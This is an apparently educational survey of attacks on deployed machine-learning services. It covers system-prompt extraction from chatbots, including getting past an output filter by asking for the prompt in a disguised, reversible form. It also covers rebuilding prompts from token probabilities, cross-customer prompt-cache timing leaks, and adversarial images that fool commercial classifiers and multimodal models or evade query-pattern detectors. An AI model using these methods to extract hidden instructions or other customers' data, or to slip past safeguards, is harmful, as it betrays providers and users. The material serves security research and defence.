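A developer might strip out odd strings or paraphrase its training data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that human readers and automated scanners do not notice, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. But an owner has to plant a canary before a developer collects the text, so the method does not work for books already in circulation.

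### Faces rebuilt from a classifier

An attacker can use model inversion without having a record to test. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Their method starts with a blank or rough image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence score for a chosen person. Tramèr's team later made this attack more efficient by copying the model first.

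Shokri and colleagues explain that the result, which looks like a recovered photograph, is closer to an average of everything in a class. In face recognition, each class contains pictures of one person, so the average looks like that person. When they ran the same kind of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes contain many different aeroplanes, dogs or trucks, the images were unrecognisable. At best, the truck image vaguely resembled an average of all the trucks.

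Inversion also gives little evidence of whether a person's record was in the training data. In an earlier study, Fredrikson's team used a model that chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer patients' genetic traits. According to Shokri and colleagues, the inferences were only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, because the link between genes and dose holds for everyone.

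Later attacks did not need confidence scores. In 2022, Mostafa Kahla and colleagues created realistic faces with an image generator trained on public photographs, and used only the label that the target model gave each face. They adjusted each face, moving it away from the boundary with other people's labels, until similar faces also received the chosen person's label. A separate face-recognition model matched most of the results to the right person. However, much of the realistic detail comes from the generator, so even a convincing face is a new picture of the person and need not match any photograph in the training data.

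## Recovering hidden instructions and other customers' prompts

A deployed language model also handles text that never enters its training data. Most products start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. It might give the assistant a name, describe its tools and list requests to refuse. The same servers process other customers' prompts and may save part of the computation for reuse. Attackers have tried to recover both system prompts and other customers' prompts.

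Companies hide system prompts partly to protect their business. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent, so the prompt may be most of what sets a product apart. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) notes that people buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces. A leaked prompt can also help someone misuse the product. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that allows detailed answers in an educational context, so an attacker who reads it knows to invent one.

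### Asking the model for its prompt

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested how often a model reveals its prompt to a user who asks for it. They wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They then gave 11 models hidden prompts, 853 in all, from three collections and sent each request in a fresh conversation. Attacking one prompt cost less than $1 on GPT-4.

They counted a recovery as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt word for word, and as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The table gives averages over the three collections for some of the models:

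| Model | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

An attacker can't check a recovered prompt against the true one, and a language model can easily invent a plausible prompt. But invented prompts tend to change from one attempt to the next, so agreement between attempts suggests that a prompt is real. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 recovered texts to estimate how much of the true prompt each contained, based on its agreement with texts from other attempts. When the estimate was above 90%, the text was genuine more than 90% of the time on the models they examined closely, except Alpaca, where it was genuine 80% of the time.

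They also obtained consistent prompts from ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet by requesting them in other languages and translating the replies. They checked Claude's against an earlier version that was public, and the recovered text lacked three of that version's sentences and had one extra. Several languages gave the same result, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions.

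Bing Chat's instructions told it not to discuss them, but it revealed them anyway. A company can also check each reply and block any that shares five words in a row with the prompt. In tests, this filter stopped the original attack. But when the researchers asked for the text in a disguised form that they could reverse, they still recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama 2 Chat 70B. The filter protects more capable models less, because they can follow the instructions for disguising the text. The researchers recovered almost nothing from the much weaker Alpaca, which couldn't follow those instructions.

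### Prompt secrecy in 2026

Zheng and colleagues automated the attack with an AI agent that chooses among 28 kinds of request and learns which ones work on a given model. In January 2026 they ran it on 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them. This is weak evidence that they recovered the true prompts, because they couldn't see them and counted a success whenever different requests produced similar descriptions. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as honesty. Training alone could make a model describe itself that way, even without a hidden prompt. Eleven of the models also named the wrong developer, which a company is unlikely to do in its own instructions.

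Their checks against known prompts are more convincing. xAI had published the prompt for its Grok model, and the recovered version scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, disclosed its instructions when asked directly, and the instructions recovered from one of its helper agents closely matched text in the software Anthropic distributes.

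The team also gave four leading models its own prompts and tested two defences. The average similarity between the recovered and original prompts was 0.72 without protection and 0.68 when the prompt included an order not to reveal its contents. A detailed description of the attacks lowered it to 0.59. These scores don't measure how much of the text was recovered, and two prompts on the same subject can score fairly high even with different wording. But neither defence kept the gist secret, so developers shouldn't put anything in a system prompt that would cause harm if made public.

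### Rebuilding a prompt from probabilities

Even when a model refuses to repeat its prompt, the prompt affects every token it predicts. In language model inversion, an attacker trains a second model to reconstruct the prompt from those predictions. Suppose the model from the earlier example is continuing "She drank a cup of", and a hidden instruction tells it to write about Japan. The instruction might raise the probability of "matcha" from 0.01% to 0.5%. The next word will probably still be "tea", but an attacker who sees the probabilities can detect the difference.

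In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms. Each change still affected the model's predictions much later in the text, mostly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. They then trained an inverter to recover prompts from such probabilities, using 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for the next token. The inverter was itself a language model, so they cut each list into 42 pieces and fed these in as if they were words.

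The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of Llama. An inverter trained on the chat model's written replies recovered none exactly. Many errors involved names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize came back as a question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer.

The method needs nearly all the probabilities. If an API returns only a few, an attacker can recover the rest through logit bias, as in the attack on the last layer. Recovering a single prompt this way would take 320,000 queries, at ten queries for each of 32,000 tokens.

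Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made this much cheaper with the same fact that reveals a model's width, d: slightly more than d logits determine all the others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 measurements instead of about 100,000. The researchers could then afford to use the probabilities from many steps of the reply, which helped because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. The table shows how often they recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat exactly:

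| Type of prompt | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.6% | 13.0% |

System prompts were far harder to recover. The method's BLEU score, which measures overlapping wording, was 79 on ordinary prompts but 11 on a collection of system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples raised the GPT Store score to 16. Nazir and colleagues think chat training makes models less likely to echo their instructions.

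The attacker also has to train the inverter, and one trained on a particular model did much worse on others. Collecting 16 steps of probabilities for 2 million prompts from a model as wide as GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 150 billion measurements. Removing logit bias blocks the attack, and some but not all providers had done so by 2025. Inverters that need only text don't depend on logit bias. *PTP* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on reversed text, which starts from a reply and predicts backward, token by token, to the prompt.

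### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

Response times can reveal what other customers have sent. Before answering, a model computes a set of internal values for every token of the prompt, and many services store these values in a prompt cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the service reuses the values for that part and replies sooner. Each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the stored values still apply when the prompts end differently.

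Caching also saves customers money. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of the usual input price for cached text on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026. Both required a prompt to have at least 1,024 tokens for caching.

When customers share a cache, someone who sends a leaked company memo and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another customer recently sent the same memo. A single fast reply is weak evidence, though, because network delays and server load also affect reply times.

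Gu, Li and colleagues therefore used a statistical test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). One account, representing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and asked for a one-token reply, so that almost all of the response time was spent processing the prompt. They collected 250 of these response times and 250 for completely new prompts.

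The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of replies that have arrived by a given time. If 60% of the replies to repeated prompts arrive within 0.3 seconds but 20% of the replies to new ones do, the gap at that point is 40 percentage points. With 250 response times in each set, a gap of about 30 points meets the researchers' standard, which allows about one false alarm in 100 million tests. The most demanding version, in which the victim sent each prompt 25 times, cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

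### Seven shared caches and an embedding model

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within a customer's organisation, as its documentation said. OpenAI did the same for the chat model tested, GPT-4o mini, but shared the cache for its embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, among all customers.

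A timing test can miss a cache that exists. DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing cached text, but the researchers found no difference in its response times.

The OpenAI result also revealed the design of the company's embedding model, which OpenAI had not published. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In an encoder, every token's values depend on the whole text, so a new ending would make the stored values useless. OpenAI's model replied faster even when the ending changed, so, assuming it was a transformer, it had to be a decoder, in which each token's values depend only on the text up to that point.

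The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting caching better. OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

### From confirming a prompt to reading it

The timing test can only confirm a guess. An attacker who already has a document can find out whether someone sent it recently, but not who. To read an unknown prompt, the attacker would have to start from a known beginning, try every possible next token, keep the one that is in the cache and repeat.

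Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache and later attempts find it there. A single wrong token also prevents the attacker from recovering the tokens after it. An earlier simulated attack did recover prompts, but it ran on a local machine, cleared the cache between measurements and still took over 200 measurements per token.

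Short prompts are hard to detect even as a whole. Gu and colleagues' detection accuracy dropped towards chance as the shared text fell well below 1,000 tokens. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the signal's strength also depends on the model's size, the server's load and its hardware. An attack is most plausible against a long standard form with a few private blanks, where the attacker knows most of the text and can list the likely answers.

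### Gateways that merge their customers

By 2026 the large providers kept their customers' caches separate, but many people reach the models through gateways, which are companies that forward queries to several providers, often through one shared account. The provider treats everyone using that account as a single customer, so they all share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a popular gateway, in late 2025. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept separate caches for accounts that connected directly. Through OpenRouter's default setting, one account's cached text was shared with another account in every Groq test but in only 4.8% of the OpenAI tests. Response times showed sharing at Fireworks as well. The caches were separate again when each customer used their own account with the provider. Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report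 and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after he gave it access.

Timing was often unnecessary in these tests because some APIs report how many input tokens came from the cache. This count helps an attacker because timing can be misleading. In one direct test at Groq, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persisted in the summer of 2026. Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, 12 allowed one account to detect another's text, one did not on the route tested, and the rest gave no clear result or were not tested. The researchers also set up five open-source gateways with a shared account, and all five leaked for both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

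Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words from a second account they controlled on one commercial route. The attack took 128 queries, or 258 with the checks that ruled out the attacker's own cached text. But each word was one of only four known possibilities, so there were 4^8, or 65,536, combinations. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same procedure would take 98,370 queries. Many routes also report cached tokens in blocks of 128, which usually hides a single correct guess. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

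### The cost of separate caches

A separate cache for each customer closes the channel, but the model then has to process identical text again for each customer. Gu and colleagues expected little loss because different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Coding assistants have weakened that argument, since they put the same long instructions before every user's request. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

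Sun and colleagues suggest sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them. In their model of a gateway's traffic, this raised costs by about 2%, while complete separation more than doubled them. But a gateway can't easily arrange either on its own. Anthropic, for example, separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace.

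*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) showed that a provider can't protect a shared cache by delaying fast replies until they look slow, because the saved time also benefits the requests waiting behind the fast one. An attacker can send short requests around the one containing the guessed text and time those. On the researchers' own server, with real traffic replayed at up to half its capacity, one attempt almost always revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Random delays had to be about ten times as long as the time saved to hide the difference. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches wherever customers need protection from each other.

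### Watching the network instead

Some attacks on private conversations require access to the victim's network traffic. Chatbots usually send their replies a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work that partly reconstructed replies from the token lengths these sizes revealed. *Mirage* (2026) also mentions attacks that use the uneven timing of speculative decoding, in which the service drafts several tokens using little compute and then checks them together.

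An eavesdropper can work without an account or a guess at the prompt, and separate caches don't prevent the attack. However, the eavesdropper must be able to observe traffic on the victim's connection, for example by running the Wi-Fi network, and an ordinary customer of the AI service can't do that.

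## Making commercial classifiers give wrong answers

Spam filters, malware scanners and photo-moderation services are all classifiers, and the people whose material they block want them to make mistakes. One way to cause a mistake is with an adversarial example, an input altered in ways that are often too slight for a person to notice. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look identical, but a traffic-sign classifier reads one as a yield sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which is harder to get. Attacks on a model's speed also use altered inputs, but they don't need the answer to be wrong.

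Small changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer because their effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and all its weights are 0.05 or −0.05. It gives the right answer a probability of 95%. If someone changes every pixel by 0.1, always in the direction that makes the right answer less likely, the logit falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.9 and that probability drops to 27%. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and would typically move the logit by only 0.14.

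The gradient of the model's error gives the right direction for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, uses only the gradient's signs:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient)

where ε is the most that any pixel may change. Someone who has the weights can calculate the gradient directly. A customer has to calculate it on a different model, estimate it from the target's scores, or manage with labels alone.

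### Attacks through a surrogate

Papernot's team trained digit classifiers on the services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using their own accounts, and then attacked them using only the labels the services returned. For one attack on MetaMind they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a small neural network on the labels. They then made a new image from each old one by moving it in the direction that changed the network's answer fastest:

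new x = x + λ × sign(gradient of the surrogate's score for the service's label)

In each round, the service labelled the new images and the team retrained the network. The collection doubled each time, reaching 6,400 images after six rounds. The team had also tried training surrogates on random noise, but those surrogates learned nothing useful.

The resulting surrogate classified 67% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for MetaMind's model. But when the team used the surrogate's gradient to alter test digits, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of them. A surrogate that started from 150 standard test images raised this to 84.2%. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of surrogate and target were correlated, which helps to explain why the attacks worked even with an inaccurate surrogate.

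The table shows how often the Amazon and Google models misread altered digits. The 2,000-query attacks augmented only a sample of the images in later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the changes.

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
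| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

At Amazon's price, 6,400 queries cost 64 cents, and the attacker can reuse the surrogate for any number of images. But these attacks changed pixels by up to 30% of the brightness range. The digits remained legible, though a careful viewer would notice the changes. Both services also misread about 8% of unaltered digits.

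Some defences of the time hid the gradient by making the model's output almost flat around each training example. They didn't stop this attack, because the surrogate still had a usable gradient. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, worked much better if the added examples were altered strongly enough. In a local test, training with changes of 0.3 cut the attack's success rate to 1.3%, compared with 38.5% for changes of 0.15.

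Photographs are harder to attack than digits, especially with targeted attacks. In 2017, Yanpei Liu and colleagues used a group of ready-made surrogates to attack the image-recognition company Clarifai. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, only 18% of their targeted examples transferred. Untargeted attacks succeed much more often. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates against Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Some of these successes may have been trivial, because any change of top label counted and Google's labels overlap (a dog can be both "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal").

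Transfer is not peculiar to images. The mistakes that researchers found in copies of commercial translators also appeared in the originals.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns scores, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate. The obvious method is to change one colour value at a time and see how the score changes. A photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so estimating a single gradient by testing each value in both directions takes 536,406 queries.

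*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* instead changes all the values at once, at random, and tests each random pattern together with its opposite:

gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × Σ u(i) × [P(x + σu(i)) − P(x − σu(i))]

Here P is the score for the label the attacker wants, u(i) is one of n random patterns, and σ is a small number that sets the size of the change. An image with only two pixels shows why this works. Suppose the true gradient is (0.4, −0.2), the current score is 0.5 and σ is 0.01:

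| Pattern u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Difference / 2σ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1) | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) |

The average of the two contributions is (0.4, −0.2), the true gradient. With a real photograph, the attacker tries far fewer patterns than there are colour values, so the estimate is rough, but it usually points in a useful direction. The attacker takes a small step, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit, and estimates the gradient again. The experiments used 50 noisy copies per estimate.

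Some services score only their top few labels, which usually don't include the one the attacker wants. The attacker therefore starts with a picture of the wanted class, such as a dog, and gradually turns it into the original photograph while keeping "dog" in the list. If the service gives no scores, the attacker can add random noise to the image many times and use how often the wanted label still appears as a crude score.

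The researchers tested all three versions on a research classifier with 1,000 classes, allowing each pixel to change by at most 5% of the range. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its models at the time, which gives an idea of the cost:

| Output available | Success | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
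| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

They also tried the method on Google Cloud Vision, which published no list of its labels and returned scores that were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture of skiers that Google labelled "Dog" with a score of 91%. This was the first targeted attack on the service, but it covered only one image and used a looser limit, which let each pixel change by up to 10%. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries.

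### Following the boundary with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker could work from the top label alone, without building up an artificial score. To make a model mislabel a photograph, the paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets a different label, such as random noise or a picture of another class. It then repeats two moves: a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the photograph, and a small step towards it. If the model gives the photograph's correct label after either move, the attacker undoes that move. The image gradually moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels and looks more and more like the original.

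Close up, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the attacker takes smaller steps.

Against a standard image classifier, the attack needed about 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving, but most attackers would stop long before that. In one example, after about 10,000 queries the image looked to a person like nothing but a tiger cat, while the model still classified it as a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities, without using the confidence scores Clarifai provided. These models were harder to attack than the research models, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

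Random sideways steps waste many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the labels around a boundary point to estimate which way to go:

direction ≈ average of s(i) × u(i)

The u(i) are random patterns as before, and s(i) is +1 if the model gives a wrong label after the change and −1 if it gives the right one. The formula resembles the score-based estimator but uses s(i) instead of the change in score. The attacker moves in the estimated direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original by repeatedly halving the gap. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and makes smaller changes.

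By 2026 the number of queries had fallen much further. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* replaces the random starting pattern with one based on the photograph's coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries to make. The attack then flips parts of the pattern between lighter and darker and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. It fooled image services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga with about 10 to 20 queries.

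| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on the service's answers (2016) | Labels | Any wrong digit | 800 to 6,400 in all, then one per image |
| Twenty ready-made surrogates (2022) | Labels | Any other top label | 2.9 per image |
| Gradient estimate (2018) | All scores | A chosen label | 11,550 per image |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Top label | Any wrong label or a chosen one | About 10,000 for a convincing image |
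| Patterned start (2026) | Top label | Any wrong label | About 10 to 20 per image |

The attacks had different goals and targets, so the methods can't be ranked exactly from the table. Making a classifier return a chosen label is much harder than making it return any wrong label, which explains part of the gap between the 2018 and 2026 results.

### Making GPT and Claude describe the wrong picture

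Like classifiers, chatbots that accept images turn each picture into numbers, called an embedding, before interpreting it, though they don't choose from a list of labels. Many open models do this with CLIP, a type of image encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. Attackers use CLIP models as surrogates, altering an ordinary photograph until its embedding resembles that of a target picture. If the chatbot's own encoder has learned similar features, the chatbot will describe the target picture instead of the photograph.

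Earlier attacks often failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, noticed that the changes these attacks made to photographs looked like uniform noise, and that the models often described the altered photographs as "blurry" or "abstract". To fix this, they took a random crop of the photograph at each of 300 steps, enlarged it, and made it resemble the target. Every part of the picture then has to contain recognisable detail by itself. They averaged the results over three CLIP models and sent no practice queries to the commercial ones.

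In these tests each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target, GPT-4o compared the descriptions, and a similarity above 0.3 counted as success. The last column gives a stricter measure, the share of descriptions that contained every keyword the researchers had assigned to the target:

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | All keywords present |
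|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 3% |

The attack usually got the model to mention the wrong subject, but rarely to describe the wrong picture completely. It also depended on fairly large changes to the image, and success on GPT-4o fell to 26% when each pixel could change by at most 4 levels. Reasoning didn't protect o1, perhaps because the model reasons in text after its image encoder has made the mistake.

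The same method gave very different results on 2026 models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT models had apparently become more resistant and Claude models less resistant, although the two studies may not have used identical settings. The new paper improved the attack by averaging over many crops at every step, because the gradients from two overlapping crops had almost nothing in common. This raised success rates to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

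Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, matched small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varied the brightness and colour balance while making the changes. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five new models, with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Success rates ranged from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 76% on Claude Opus 5.

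Measured success depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of 0.9, its attack succeeded on only 3% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. The lower threshold may be enough for an attacker who wants a moderation system to miss what is in a picture, but getting a chatbot to report a specific false scene requires something closer to the higher one.

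Most of these tests used the companies' APIs, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also shows successful attacks through the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one attack, all three models described a picture of a panda as a dog.

### What happens to a picture before the model sees it

A service may shrink, crop or compress an uploaded picture before classifying it, which can remove an attacker's changes. Customers usually don't know exactly how the service does this. If it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by making each new pixel the average of 16 old ones, random noise falls to about a quarter of its strength.

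The loss matters most to an attacker who learns from queries, because the probing changes are small. The score-based attack on the research classifier used noise of about 0.001, while the steps between brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004. Saving the picture as such a file would round away most of the noise, and the attacker would pay for two queries that return the same score. The attacker can use larger probes, but this makes the estimates less accurate. They can also try to work out what the service does to its inputs, but that takes queries too.

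Transfer attacks lose less. Jia's team processed their altered pictures in several ways before sending them to six commercial models:

| Processing | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colours (4 bits per channel) | 77.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a neural network that cleans up images | 58.7% |

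Varying brightness and colour during the attack seems to make the changes more robust. Without these variations, the success rate on unprocessed pictures was 67.5%. The owner of a classifier could filter pictures more heavily, but this would also remove detail that the model needs to classify honest customers' pictures.

### The price of a flagged query

Counting all queries equally makes sense for a photo-labelling service, where no answer gets the customer into trouble. But each time a filter for malware or abusive images flags a query, the owner may slow the account down, suspend it or have a person review it. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argue that researchers should count flagged queries separately. They found that existing hard-label attacks send so many flagged queries that they would probably fail against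 such a filter.

The Boundary Attack adjusts its steps until the model classifies about half of the sideways ones correctly. For an abuse filter, a correct classification means catching the image, so an attacker who sends 10,000 queries would accumulate thousands of violations.

An attacker can reduce the number of blocked queries by sending more harmless ones. Suppose the filter blocks one version of an image and passes another, and the attacker wants to find the boundary between them to the nearest 1%. Repeatedly halving the gap takes about seven queries, and the filter blocks about half of them. Starting from the version that passes and moving 1% at a time can take 100 queries, but the filter blocks only the last. If a blocked query counts as much as 50 others, halving is equivalent to about 180 ordinary queries and the slow approach to at most about 150.

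Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks along these lines. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, and others needed far more. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) counts flagged queries more heavily than others and minimizes the weighted total, for example by dividing the gap unevenly so that fewer tests are flagged. It reports reductions of up to 40% in some settings. Such reductions may still not be enough in practice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that the redesigned attacks still trigger a few hundred flags, plenty to alert a defender.

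### Detection from a customer's earlier queries

Detectors such as PRADA check a customer's successive queries for signs of model copying. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presented the first detector to do the same for adversarial examples. The service stores a compact description of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. When the similarity passes a threshold, the service can refuse to answer or ban the account.

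The first detector was slow. According to *Blacklight* (2020), it also caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which is much faster. It reduced the success of some leading attacks to as little as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

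Those results came from attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. Researchers have since defeated published detectors, including Blacklight, by making an attack's queries less similar to one another. The 2026 attack that needs only 10 to 20 queries also evaded Blacklight every time. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but would also flag honest customers, whose queries can be unexpectedly similar, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes. For example, a photographer might upload a burst of shots. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes checking both how similar the inputs are and how the model's answers change over a series of queries.

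None of these detectors can catch an image prepared on surrogate models and submitted only once, so the 2019 paper combined its detector with adversarial training.

### What attackers do in practice

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities, compared this research with what happens to deployed systems. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify any attacker who had used gradients against a real system. The phishing pages described earlier, which got past a commercial detector, relied on cropped, masked and blurred images.

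*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It also found that the kinds of attack researchers study apply to real systems, but that researchers often give the attacker information that is seldom available. Network intrusion detectors are an extreme case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally can't query them at all, and that an attacker can't alter network traffic as freely as pixels, because the traffic still has to work.

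In 2019 the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint wrote its scores into the headers of emails it had processed. They collected these scores, trained a surrogate model on them, and used it to learn which features of an email earned good scores. According to the public record of the weakness, CVE-2019-20634, an attacker could use this knowledge to write malicious emails that score well. The attack needed neither Proofpoint's weights nor large numbers of near-identical queries.

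Still, Pearce and Landers were researchers, and their work doesn't show that any criminal has done the same. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this objection to many supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public collection kept by the non-profit MITRE. When researchers break a production system without malice, it is often unclear who else would want to and how much harm would follow.

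One explanation for the lack of real cases is that attackers have easier methods. A phisher's page only has to convince the victim, so alterations can be visible, and a blurred logo may be enough. Trying a few such changes takes no knowledge of machine learning. The phishing samples are direct evidence for this explanation because they show what some attackers did.

The other explanation is that such attacks would seldom be noticed. The phishing detector study covered only samples that the detector was uncertain about. A good adversarial example can make a model confident in a wrong answer, and the study would have missed any that did. Surrogate attacks also leave little trace, and an owner who discovers that a bad email got through has little reason to ask whether someone calculated its wording to fool the detector.

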